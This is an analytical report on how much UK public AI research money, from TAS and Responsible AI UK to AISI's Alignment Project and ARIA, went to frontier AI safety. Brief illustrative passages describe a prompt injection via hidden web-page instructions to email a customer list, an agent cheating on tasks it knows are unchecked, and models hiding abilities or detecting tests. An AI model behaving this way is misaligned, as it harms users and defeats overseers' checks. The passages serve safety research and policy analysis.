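The correlational model correctly predicts that patients on the drug are more likely to die, which could help a hospital plan its beds, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose a treatment. The causal model can also be wrong, because the calculation assumes that severity is the only relevant difference between the patients. If doctors also avoided giving the drug to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the drug would look better than it is, and a label like "causal" might make doctors trust the answer too much.

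CHAI's stated aims are about clinical data, so the hub counts as other work, although some interpretability researchers also use causal methods. For example, they change one part of a language model to see how this affects its answers.

### Collective intelligence, electronics and chemistry

AI4CI at Bristol studies how AI could help large groups of people make better decisions. The University of Glasgow's *UK scientists to supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* (2024) gives the example of software that would look for patterns in the experiences of many people with diabetes and use them to advise each patient before a crisis put them in hospital. The same data could help the NHS decide which treatments to offer. Other teams are working on pandemics, cities, finance and the environment. The University of Exeter's *Exeter experts to play key role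 in new initiative* values the hub at £12.8 million, while Bristol researchers reported £12 million. The hub's most visible achievement so far may be the national symposium it helped organise in 2025. Its research counts as other work because it concerns particular public services, not severe risks from general-purpose models.

APRIL, the electronics hub, is building AI tools to speed up work ranging from finding semiconductor materials to laying out complicated chips. After its first year, it reported much more demand from industry than expected, and shortages of usable data and computing power. UKRI's *APRIL+* describes a six-month extension, partly funded by industry, to give researchers across the country access to the hub's tools and to develop benchmarks. The demand and funding from industry are evidence that companies want such tools, but don't yet show that the tools lead to better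 chips. APRIL counts as other work, and if it succeeds, it could make advanced AI slightly cheaper to build by making chips cheaper and more efficient.

AIchemy, the chemistry hub, combines AI with robots in a closed loop. Its members include the Universities of Cambridge and Southampton, according to the Erlangen AI Hub. A model suggests an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result helps the model choose the next one. A robot testing 20 catalyst recipes a day would take 500 days to try 10,000, but a model that learned from each day's results might find a good one in a few weeks. Of the six hubs, AIchemy has the most obvious connection to a severe risk, because a similar system could search for poisons. But AIchemy aims to discover chemicals rather than prevent misuse, so it too counts as other work.

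### Where the hubs meet the responsible AI programmes

The hubs and Responsible AI UK have begun to work as one research community. On 8 and 9 September 2025, Responsible AI UK, AI4CI and the edge AI hub held the first UK AI Research Symposium at Northumbria University. Responsible AI UK counted 340 researchers from 59 institutions and more than 50 papers and 100 posters. UKAIRS's press release *UK Research and Innovation Partners Deliver UK AI Research Symposium* (2025) gives 350 researchers. Half of the attendees were students or postdoctoral researchers, and 8% came from industry.

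RAi UK's list of the symposium's main themes includes citizen-centred AI, policing and public services, education, and AI's effect on the environment. Frontier safety is not on the list, though some of the papers may have touched on it. James Dracott, EPSRC's deputy director for AI, praised the symposium for showing the effect of responsible AI research on "driving AI adoption". The call for the hubs had much the same goal. The organisers scheduled a second symposium in Edinburgh for 24 and 25 November 2026, this time with UKRI, the wider group of hubs and the doctoral training centres, according to the National Biofilms Innovation Centre's *UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS), 24-25 November 2026*.

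Many of the same people work across the programmes. Jennifer Williams, who led the Responsible AI UK project on safety-critical systems, leads Southampton's work on the edge AI hub. The University of Southampton's *National Edge AI Hub for Real Data* lists Gopal Ramchurn as another of the hub's researchers. Wendy Hall co-directs APRIL Hub and, with Sana Khareghani, chaired the first meeting of Responsible AI UK's international council. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who led the governance node in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, is a co-investigator on both Edinburgh hubs, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Researchers in informatics involved in four out of nine AI hubs announced* (2024).

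These overlaps help ideas about fairness or accountability reach engineers. They also mean that much of the advice on responsible AI comes from people with grants to develop or apply AI. That need not bias anyone, and expertise in both is useful, but it is a reason for outsiders to test some of the hubs' safety claims.

### Sorting the six

None of the six hubs is direct work on frontier safety, and only two have a part that is clearly transferable.

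| Hub | Transferable part | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models | Adversarial attacks | Image generation, fine-tuning tools, specialised benchmarks |
| Edge AI | Attacks on models and their training data | Edge computing, healthcare, vehicles |
| Collective intelligence | None identified | All |
| Healthcare | None identified | All |
| Electronics | None identified | All |
| Chemistry | None identified | All |

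If all the funding for the first two hubs counted as transferable, EPSRC's share would be about £19 million, a third of its spending on the six. That figure is far too high. The only transferable part with a published funding figure is Lancaster's £500,000, and the generative models hub has spent much of its effort on making models cheaper and easier to use.

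## Public grants made expressly for AI safety, for comparison

The hubs and the responsible AI programmes had other main purposes, so their small share of frontier safety work may reflect what officials asked for. Grants created specifically for AI safety are a useful comparison. AISI has run most of them since 2024, and UKRI has been involved in two.

### What "systemic" safety means

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* put the total at up to £8.5 million. Applications opened that October. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes a first phase of £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest promised for later phases.

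Until then, AISI had mostly studied what it calls model safety, which covers how models themselves could cause harm and how people could misuse them, according to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, defines systemic safety as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. In the case of cyberattacks, an example from the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, model safety researchers measure how much a model helps an attacker, while systemic safety researchers study how vulnerable infrastructure is to the attack and how to protect it.

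Suppose a software company announces a flaw in the controls that a water supplier uses. With a model's help, attackers need 5 days to exploit the flaw, and the supplier takes 30 days to install the repair, so it is exposed for 25 days. Better safeguards on the model might delay the attackers until day 10, which would cut the exposure to 20 days. If the supplier installed the repair in 7 days, it would be exposed for only 2 days, even without better safeguards. Faster repairs would also help against attackers who use a model without safeguards.

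The weakness of this approach is that someone has to do it separately for every water supplier, bank and hospital. It also depends on knowing roughly what the danger is, which is harder when the worry is that a model will pursue its own goals.

Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, presented the grants mainly as a way to build public trust so that people would adopt AI faster.

### How AISI chose the projects

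EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the competition, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) made the final decision. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those, and AISI picked 20. Fewer than 7% of applications succeeded, close to the 6% success rate in Responsible AI UK's research competitions.

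AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, but it is unclear whether it did so. Funders that use such lotteries usually argue that reviewers can agree on the best and worst bids but not on how to rank those in the middle.

AISI published the titles of the 20 projects and short descriptions of their themes. The grouping below is based on those.

| Subject | Awards | Example |
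|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of AI agents | 4 | Whether agents compete or collude in games |
| How AI systems make decisions | 1 | Choices with no best answer |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 1 | Keeping data confidential while a model runs |
| AI incidents | 1 | How to investigate and learn from them |
| Particular sectors | 5 | Language models in hospitals |
| Work and public services | 3 | Improving safety in the workplace |
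| Disinformation | 2 | False content that could cause public disorder |
| Privacy | 2 | Software that works out where a photograph was taken |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | BRA(AI)N |

The first seven projects are direct or transferable work by the test used for the UKRI programmes. If each received the full £200,000, they would account for £1.4 million, or 35% of the first phase. That is a much larger share than in BRAID, but most projects in the phase concern a particular sector, workplaces, disinformation or privacy. Many of them would have fitted easily into Responsible AI UK.

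Several winners already had senior roles in the UKRI programmes. Gina Neff, deputy leader of Responsible AI UK, won a grant to study safety at work. Jack Stilgoe, BRAID's fellow at AISI, is on the team studying photographs. Michael Bronstein and Themis Prodromakis, who each lead an AI hub, won grants on the accuracy of information and on investment.

### An agent that uses a computer

Two Oxford projects are the closest to frontier safety, and both count here as direct work. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes the first as a study of "operating systems AI agents", led by Adel Bibi. These agents use a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

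An agent may follow instructions from the wrong person. Suppose an employee asks one to book a train, and it opens a web page with hidden instructions to email the company's customer list to a stranger. The agent reads the employee's request and the hidden instructions in much the same way, and may follow both.

The project's title includes "formulations, evaluations, and certification". A formulation is an exact statement of what counts as safe. It has to cover who gave the instruction as well as what the agent did, because emailing the customer list is harmful in this case but would be fine if the employee had asked for it.

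Suppose researchers test an agent by planting hidden instructions in 300 web pages, and it ignores them all. If the agent obeyed 1% of such instructions, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But an agent that met 1,000 such pages a day could still obey almost ten of them, and an attacker may invent a trick that the researchers never tried.

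Certification is meant to address that problem by proving something about every input of a certain kind. For example, researchers might prove that changing the screen by less than a certain amount cannot alter the agent's next click. Such a proof would protect against slightly altered images, like those UNICAD was built to detect. It would do less against someone who controls everything on a web page.

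### Teaching a machine that some choices are hard

The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang lead the other Oxford project, "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". AISI says the project is about improving decision theory so that AI systems make safer and more aligned choices.

Chang's idea of parity concerns options that are hard to rank. Suppose a council can turn a piece of land into a quiet garden or a playground, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a garden slightly improved by one more bench would be better than the playground. Most people would still find the choice hard, so the original options were not equal, and Chang calls them "on a par".

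An AI system that gives every option a single score cannot represent this, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. It will pick the garden because of the extra bench and give no sign that the choice was close.

One way to represent hard choices is to use a range of weights instead of a single one. Say the garden scores 8 for quiet and 3 for play, while the playground scores 3 and 8. If *w* is the weight on quiet, the totals are

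garden = 3 + 5*w*, playground = 8 − 5*w*.

The garden wins if *w* is above 0.5. If reasonable people put *w* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, neither option wins for all of them. Raising the garden's score for quiet to 8.2 lowers the crossing point only to 0.49, so the choice is still hard. A system that checked the whole range could return such decisions to people.

Some philosophers doubt that parity exists and think words like "better" are merely vague in these cases. The idea's practical value doesn't depend on who is right, since a system could usefully stop and ask in either case. But a system that asks too often would be a nuisance, and one that had learned the wrong values might miss hard choices that people would recognize.

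### The second phase

There is no sign that the second phase took place. The projects were to start on 5 February 2025 and last a year, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*. AISI had said that a main measure of their success would be whether they identified good subjects for larger grants. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page later listed the 20 projects as under way but mentioned no successor, which leaves up to £4.5 million of the announced money unaccounted for.

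A change of priorities may explain this. Nine days after the projects' start date, ministers renamed AISI. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Studies of AI in courts or workplaces fit those priorities less well.

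AISI's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million for grants of up to £200,000. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's subjects, which include preventing misuse and keeping people in control of AI systems that act on their own. The fund drew over a hundred applications in three months, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. That summer AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants for the systemic grants to apply to a third scheme, the Alignment Project.

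### The £9 million partnership with the United States

The government's February 2024 package included £9 million for British and American researchers to work together on "safer, responsible, and trustworthy AI" and on using AI in science. A project on fairness in hiring or on discovering new materials could have met those terms.

It is unclear how the £9 million was divided. BRAID's seven UK–US projects, whose rules allowed little technical safety work, would account for at most £840,000, even if all their AHRC money came from this source. Some of the remaining £8 million or so may have paid for technical safety work, but the announcement did not require it, so none of the £9 million counts here as funding for direct work.

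### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much closer to being purely frontier safety funding. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making advanced AI act as people intend and keeping it under human control. Governments, charities and companies fund it jointly. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

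The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 7% of applicants succeeded, almost the same share as for the systemic grants. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, as AISI now says on its website, the average grant was about £450,000.

One of the grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Part of their project concerns what an AI system should remember. A simple example shows why memory might matter. Suppose an agent gains 1 point each time it cheats on a task but loses 50 if inspectors catch it, and they check one task in 20. If the agent can tell which tasks they are checking, it will cheat on the other 19. If its designers remove the memories that let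 it tell, cheating on any task earns an average of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 points,

and the agent does better by behaving. This works only if the checks look exactly like ordinary tasks, which is hard to arrange if models can recognise an evaluation.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. Two versions of a model can fit the training data equally well but behave differently afterwards, and developers cannot easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein helped develop a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If developers knew that a set-up produced the worse version 30% of the time, they could look for changes that reduced that figure. The team still has to find out whether the method works on large models and whether better prediction gives developers more control.

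A third grant went to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Bengio is also on the project's advisory board. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and it is unclear what part, if any, the board had in choosing the grants. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in research on the safety of models like theirs, and under AISI's rules each funder can score applications by its own criteria. But the companies' money pays for research done by others.

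UKRI has been a named funder since the launch, but neither AISI nor the government said how much it contributed when announcing the project. Whatever UKRI paid would count as direct work. Some of the £27 million came from companies, charities and foreign governments, and the winners are in eight countries, so the total does not measure British public spending.

The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute has since said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

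### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body separate from UKRI, funds research with a high risk of failure and gives its programme directors wide freedom to design programmes and choose teams. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, which is larger than the Alignment Project's and almost twice the £31 million first announced for Responsible AI UK.

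The programme's original idea resembles the drone proof in the section on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. Researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen. A powerful AI system would propose a plan for running the grid and a proof that the chance of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject the plan if the proof failed. Engineers would need to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification, but not the AI system.

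This counts as direct work because it is meant to keep very capable systems under control. It has the same limits as the drone proof, since both depend on an accurate model and a precise specification.

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says that the agency changed parts of the programme to strengthen "the technical foundations and tooling needed for future approaches". ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, wrote that the agency had made "bold revisions" to keep up with rapid advances in AI. The changes suggest that ARIA now gives more priority to building the tools than to demonstrating the whole system. In July 2025, ARIA also signed an agreement to work with AISI.

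### How a call selects its applicants

By deciding which calls to answer, researchers usually do much to determine what kind of research the public pays for, before reviewers choose the few successful applications. The keystone call of 2023 led to projects on medicine and law, public audits and criminal justice. The terms set out in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* would have suited very different people.

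| | Keystone projects | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Organisations, harms and benefits, or regulation | Stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions |
| Who could lead | UK universities and public research bodies | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide |
| Team | Several institutions, with technical and non-technical members | No required mix |
| Usual grant | £2m to £3.5m | £50,000 to £1m |
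| Share of cost paid | 80% | 100% of eligible costs |
| Length | Up to 47 months | Usually 6 to 24 months |

A computer scientist who wanted to find out whether language models hide their abilities during tests would have needed a plan worth at least £2 million to bid for a keystone grant, with partners at other universities and in subjects such as law or sociology. She would also have had to explain how her work supported UKRI's wish for an "AI-enabled economy". For the Alignment Project, she could start with a 500-word description of the problem, and her subject clearly falls within the question of how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. If AISI shortlisted her, one of its researchers would help her improve the proposal.

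A criminologist's study of how magistrates understand AI evidence would fit the keystone call well, but it would probably fail the Alignment Project's first criterion, relevance.

The two calls also name different disciplines. The keystone call lists 13 subjects as examples, including applied ethics, management science and sociology, but not mathematics or economics. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups its alignment questions by discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so an economist new to AI safety can find a question that uses skills she already has. AISI's list of successful fields includes mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

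Factors other than wording may also explain the different results. Interest in alignment grew between 2023 and 2025, and the Alignment Project paid the full eligible cost. It could also offer up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute in the coalition. Some keystone applicants may also have proposed frontier safety projects but not won funding.

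The systemic grants help separate these explanations. AISI ran them and put "AI safety" in the title, but the scope was "deliberately broad" and included education, the media, law and health. Most of the winning projects were close to ordinary responsible AI research, and several came from the same people. Putting safety in the title was apparently not enough to change what researchers proposed. The Alignment Project, by contrast, set two narrow questions about dangerous actions by AI systems and funded 60 projects on them.

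## How much of the money went to frontier safety

The share of the £159.9 million that went to frontier safety was 0.06% on the strictest count and 37% on the most generous. Most of the gap comes from large grants where only part of the research could help with frontier models, and the cost of those parts is mostly unknown.

### One table for the four programmes

The base is the sum of the four headline budgets:

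33 + 31 + 15.9 + 80 = £159.9 million.

UKRI and the universities announced this money in pieces, so some of it is easy to count twice. The £10.5 million for the keystone projects is part of Responsible AI UK's budget. The University of Aberdeen's *Major funding for flagship research project on AI in law enforcement* describes the projects as the "pillars" of the £31 million programme. BRAID's £15.9 million already includes the £2 million for scoping studies and the £7.6 million for its second phase. Counting these three sums again would inflate the base by £20.1 million, or 13%.

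The base excludes the £4 million that UKRI added to Responsible AI UK in 2024. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* page, last updated in November 2026, lists slightly different totals: £33.7 million for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) and £30.7 million for Responsible AI UK. Neither the exclusion nor the different totals would change any of the shares below by as much as one percentage point.

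| Programme | Dates | Budget | Direct | Transferable (whole grants) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | 2020 to 2024 | £33.0m | 0 | £12.9m: security, functionality and verifiability nodes | £20.1m |
| Responsible AI UK | May 2023 to March 2028 | £31.0m | 0 | £7.2m: AdSoLve, PHAWM, DOMINOS, PACER | £23.8m |
| BRAID | October 2022 to May 2029 | £15.9m | £0.1m: fellowship at AISI | £0.4m: red-teaming fellowship, assurance study | £15.4m |
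| Three mathematics hubs | 2024 to 2029 | £20.0m | 0 | £20.0m | 0 |
| Generative models hub | From 2024 | £9.6m | 0 | £9.6m | 0 |
| Edge AI hub | 2024 to 2029 | £9.6m | 0 | £9.6m | 0 |
| Four other hubs | From 2024 | £40.8m | 0 | 0 | £40.8m |
| **Total** | | **£159.9m** | **£0.1m** | **£59.7m** | **£100.1m** |

The transferable column includes the full value of every grant that has a transferable part, so it is deliberately too high.

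The TAS figure is an estimate, because UKRI announced the programme's funding as a single sum. About £3 million went to the smaller responsibility projects. Dividing the other £30 million equally between the hub and the six nodes gives £4.3 million each, or £12.9 million for three nodes. The hub probably cost more than a node, because it also ran the programme's training and events, so the three nodes probably received less than this.

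The table's figures for the hubs come from the two funding calls. EPSRC set aside £20 million for the three mathematics hubs, and UKRI offered each of the other six up to £9.6 million, which is 80% of £12 million. Figures from the universities and their partners are less suitable because they sometimes include money from other sources. For example, the Newton Gateway to Mathematics gives £9.5 million for ProbAI, which apparently includes about £1 million from partners.

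### Three shares

The strict share counts direct work only. One award qualifies, Jack Stilgoe's fellowship at AISI:

£0.094m / £159.9m = 0.06%.

Even this is slightly too high, because DSIT paid part of the cost.

The middle share adds transferable projects whose main subject is large language models. AdSoLve is the only clear case, and it received about £3.5 million:

(0.094 + 3.5) / 159.9 = 2.2%.

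PHAWM doesn't count as frontier safety because it is mostly about audits by members of the public, and its tests of language models cost too little to change the total noticeably.

The AI Hub in Generative Models is harder to classify. It says it aims to make generative models "more customisable, reliable and trustworthy", and it studies language models among others. But many of its results concern image generators, and one of its working groups builds tools for designing molecules. Including all of the hub's funding would raise the middle share from 2.2% to about 8%.

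The wide share adds everything else in the transferable column:

(0.1 + 59.7) / 159.9 = 37%.

Using the sums from the calls, AdSoLve, the generative models hub and the three mathematics hubs come to 3.5 + 9.6 + 20 = £33.1 million, or 21% of the base. It would be quicker to give each hub the average award of £8.9 million (£80 million divided by nine), but this overstates the total, at 3.5 + 4 × 8.9 = £39.1 million, or 24%, because the mathematics hubs were smaller than the others.

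### The decision that matters most

The result depends far more on whether to count grants in full than on how to classify any single project. Of the £59.8 million in the wide count, £55.6 million went to grants that mix transferable work with other work: the three TAS nodes, PHAWM and five of the hubs. The table below shows the effect of changing one decision at a time.

| Decision | Wide share |
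|---|---|
| Count whole grants | 37% |
| Put Responsible AI UK in the base at £25m, UKRI's probable contribution | 39% |
| Treat AdSoLve and PHAWM as other work | 33% |
| Treat the three mathematics hubs as other work | 25% |
| Count half of each mixed grant | 20% |
| Count a quarter of each mixed grant | 11% |
| Count a tenth of each mixed grant | 6% |

The realistic fraction depends on whether one looks at plans or results. When the Erlangen hub began, the University of Oxford (2024) listed four questions for it to answer, three of which concern when models fail, how to make them safer, or how to build systems that understand their own limitations. Those questions suggest that most of the hub's work would be transferable, but few of the papers it has listed so far are about language models. At the edge AI hub, the one clearly transferable part with a published budget accounts for about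 5% of the grant.

Results are better evidence than plans, though a paper can be useful for safety without mentioning language models. A tenth to a quarter of each mixed grant therefore seems a reasonable guess, which would put direct and transferable work together at 6% to 11% of the money. Almost all of that is transferable work, meaning research done for another purpose that someone would still have to adapt for frontier safety.

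The result also depends on which programmes are counted. The base excludes the £117 million that UKRI invested in 2023 in 12 centres to train about 900 doctoral students in AI. The shortlist for this funding (UKRI, 2023) included a centre at York on the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems, which could count as transferable for the same reasons as parts of TAS. If the base included all 12 centres, and York's was the only transferable one and received an average award, the wide share would fall from 37% to 25%.

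### Other counts

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how much UKRI money went to frontier safety. In the nearest comparisons, writers take money that a funder has already labelled as safety and ask whether it is enough. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presumes that the American foundation Open Philanthropy spends more on safety each year than the project's original £15 million, but gives no figure for the foundation's spending. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, asked whether safety funding could keep up with the growth of the AI industry.

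The estimated share varies widely with the labels used to classify programmes. No programme in the £159.9 million base has "alignment" or "frontier safety" in its title, so counting only those terms gives a share of zero, close to the strict share. Counting programmes with "responsible" or "trustworthy" in their titles or stated purpose would include TAS, Responsible AI UK and BRAID, which together make up half the base.

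A better count would start from the summaries in UKRI's public database of grants. Two people would sort the grants independently and publish the cases where they disagreed. They should also report how often they agreed on the transferable grants, because most grants are plainly other work and two people could agree on those without reading carefully. The count would also need records from Responsible AI UK, because the consortium chose its projects after UKRI made the main award. A single entry for the consortium would not show that AdSoLve and a project on AI-generated music belong in different categories.

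### Whether the programmes came too early

The share may be small because officials designed the programmes before frontier risk was on the political agenda. The dates support this for most of the money. TAS and Responsible AI UK were under way before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and EPSRC had shortlisted the hubs by May of that year. EPSRC's list of bids for the mathematics hubs includes Sidharth Jaggi's INFORMED-AI (UKRI, 2023). UKRI's *Artificial Intelligence Hubs for Real Data* (2023) lists the generative models hub and the edge AI hub.

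However, at least £18.1 million (11% of the base) was still open at the time of the summit: £10.5 million for the keystone projects and £7.6 million for BRAID's second phase. The only direct award found in the four programmes came after the summit, but it was worth less than £100,000.

The hubs could also have changed direction later. UKRI expected the six applied hubs to move money and effort to "emergent problems" and let each request up to £1 million for a flexible fund, whose permitted uses included responding to new priorities. If each hub had spent half the maximum on frontier safety, the total would have been £3 million, about 32 times the value of the AISI fellowship. UKRI did not require this, and a chemistry hub would have had little reason to do it.

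Timing therefore explains why frontier safety was missing from the original designs, but it explains less well what the programmes funded from late 2023 onwards.

### Whether the work belonged to AISI and ARIA

Another explanation is that the government assigned frontier safety to other bodies. AISI received £100 million to evaluate advanced models, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, almost as much as the four UKRI programmes combined on the widest count. Ottoline Leyser, then UKRI's chief executive, called AISI's work "vital" when the government announced the systemic safety grants in May 2024.

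The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) divides the work more explicitly. AISI would evaluate the models, and outside researchers would help society manage the changes AI might bring. On this view, it makes sense for universities to study hospitals and courts, which they know well, and for a government institute to study unreleased models, which companies may be unwilling to share with hundreds of academics.

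There is also some evidence that academics found a place for technical safety work outside UKRI. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker said ARIA was "creating space" for rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety. Their project uses probabilistic models to check automated business processes against safety benchmarks.

Suppose an AI system handles 5,000 refund requests a month for a company and wrongly approves 2% of them, or 100. If a second program checks the decisions and catches 90% of those errors, the company should expect ten wrong refunds a month. If the two programs tend to fail on the same requests and the second catches only half of the errors, 50 will get through. Researchers can model both cases and calculate whether the company would still meet its limit on wrong refunds. The method could be useful for AI agents, but this application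 is ordinary business software, so funding with "safeguarded" in its name also needs sorting project by project.

The main objection to the division-of-labour argument is that the AI Security Institute's grants have been short and irregular. It funded the systemic safety projects for only a year and doesn't expect to repeat the Alignment Project in 2026, whereas the hubs have five years of funding. A university needs that kind of stability to appoint a lecturer or build a research group.

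The AI Security Institute has also said that it set up the Alignment Project to help close a gap in alignment research, which suggests that existing arrangements did not already cover the subject. UKRI helped fund the project, so it has some involvement in the field.

The division of labour explains UKRI's choices after Bletchley better than the other explanations considered here. Whether it was a good arrangement depends on whether AISI and ARIA will pay for long-term university research as well as evaluations and short projects.

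### Whether present harms deserved the money

Some researchers would say the low share is right because AI is already hurting people. BRAID's directors, Vallor and Luger, and Gina Neff of Responsible AI UK have called for attention to present harms. Helen Kennedy, who leads a £750,000 UKRI project on public attitudes to AI, told the University of Southampton when the funding was announced that public voices should have much more influence on AI research and policy.

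A good argument for this position is that researchers can observe present harms and check whether a remedy works. If a police force changes how it uses facial recognition, researchers can count wrongful stops before and after, but nobody can count the pandemics that a safeguard prevented. Present harms also tend to fall on people who have little power over the technology and cannot easily pay for research.

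People concerned about severe risks can reply that the size of the possible loss matters as well as how easy it is to measure. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. It would save ten lives on average, even though it would almost certainly appear to have achieved nothing. But nobody knows whether one in 100,000 is a sensible figure. A sceptic could reasonably put it at one in a billion, which would make the benefit negligible.

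Someone who accepts the case for studying present harms could still think the £159.9 million was badly divided. TAS, Responsible AI UK and BRAID account for £79.9 million, and not all of that went to studying harms. The nine hubs received the other £80 million, mostly to develop or apply AI. Moving a tenth of the hubs' money to frontier safety would have raised the strict share from 0.06% to about 5% without taking anything from research on policing, work or the arts.

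The argument from present harms is therefore a good defence of BRAID and much of Responsible AI UK, but not of the £40.8 million UKRI spent on four applied hubs with no identified transferable work. UKRI funded those hubs mainly for scientific and economic reasons, and anyone defending them would need to argue that faster chip design or better healthcare was worth more than safety research of either kind.

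### Whether universities had the computers and the models

Frontier models are expensive to train and run, and companies keep the most important details secret, so academics might have been unable to do useful frontier safety research even with a grant. Jakob Foerster of Oxford made a related point about AI research in general when UKRI announced his new laboratory in 2026. He said the UK could not win the AI race simply by trying to outspend the largest companies on data and computing.

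The terms of the mathematics call give this explanation some support. EPSRC allowed each hub to request up to £400,000 for larger equipment and said the competition was not designed for major capital spending. The £400,000 would buy 16 advanced AI chips at an assumed price of £25,000 each, leaving nothing for the computers around them. The hubs could also apply to use shared national facilities.

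UKRI's more recent terms are very different. According to Research Connect's *Opportunity to Lead a Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the call that led to Foerster's laboratory offered 3 million hours of chip time on the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers, alongside an 18-month research grant. Eighteen months is about 13,100 hours, so that is equivalent to

3,000,000 / 13,100 ≈ 230 chips

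running day and night. At an assumed £2 an hour, it would be worth £6 million, as much as EPSRC's maximum contribution to the research grant itself.

The Alignment Project took a similar approach in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that researchers would get computing resources from Amazon and Anthropic. If a lack of computing power had been the main obstacle in 2023, UKRI could have tried to arrange something similar, though the national computing network was smaller then.

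A lot of frontier safety research also needs little computing power. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum described the Alignment Project's agenda as surprisingly theoretical, with topics in game theory and information theory. Economists can work out, without running a model, when an AI agent would gain by cheating. Other researchers can test commercial models by sending them questions over the internet, as the PHAWM team did.

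Lack of access to a model's internal workings is a more serious limit. To find out whether a model can detect that it is being tested, researchers can compare its answers on obvious and disguised tests, but a model that behaves well on both may have detected both. With access to the weights, they can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears only during tests, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can do this on models with publicly released weights, but the results may not hold for the strongest private models.

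Limited computing power and access help explain why universities did not train or inspect frontier models, but not why there was so little theory, cheap testing or research on how to govern them.

### UKRI's plans since February 2026

If the programmes neglected frontier safety mainly because officials wrote the calls too early, UKRI's newer plans should give it more attention.

UKRI's first AI strategy, published in February 2026, committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026 to 2030. This is ten times the £159.9 million in the four earlier programmes and, according to UKRI, its largest single area of investment for the period. National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* notes that the total includes work UKRI will do for DSIT and that the final division of the money depends on detailed plans.

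The main strategy document, UKRI's *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*, mentions alignment once, in the foreword. Charlotte Deane, who leads both EPSRC and UKRI's AI programme, writes there that UKRI must "understand and take account of" alignment, environmental impact, malicious use and regulation. None of the six priority areas that follow mentions alignment, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. "Frontier" appears only where UKRI says it wants Britain to attract "frontier labs".

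One of the six areas is "responsible and trustworthy AI". Under it, UKRI promises technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation" and work on the social side of using AI. It wants validated systems in regulated sectors by 2031, with evidence that they are safe, fair and accountable. This is again domain trustworthiness, which would help a hospital or a bank more directly than someone trying to control a frontier model.

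Other parts of the framework could produce more transferable work than the old programmes did. UKRI wants Britain to lead in explainable AI, AI agents, and "human-in-the-loop" systems, where a person checks or approves what the AI does. Research on how to supervise agents could be very useful for frontier safety. For example, a team could study how many requests one person can check properly. If an agent asks for approval 2,000 times in an eight-hour shift, its supervisor has about 14 seconds for each request and may start approving everything. But UKRI gives economic growth and wider adoption as its main reasons for investing in AI, so researchers may concentrate on making agents productive.

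The first spending decisions follow the same pattern as the framework. The strategy's launch announcement highlighted up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer, all of which had been announced before. None of this money, up to £423 million in total, is specifically for safety, although safety researchers may be able to use the computers.

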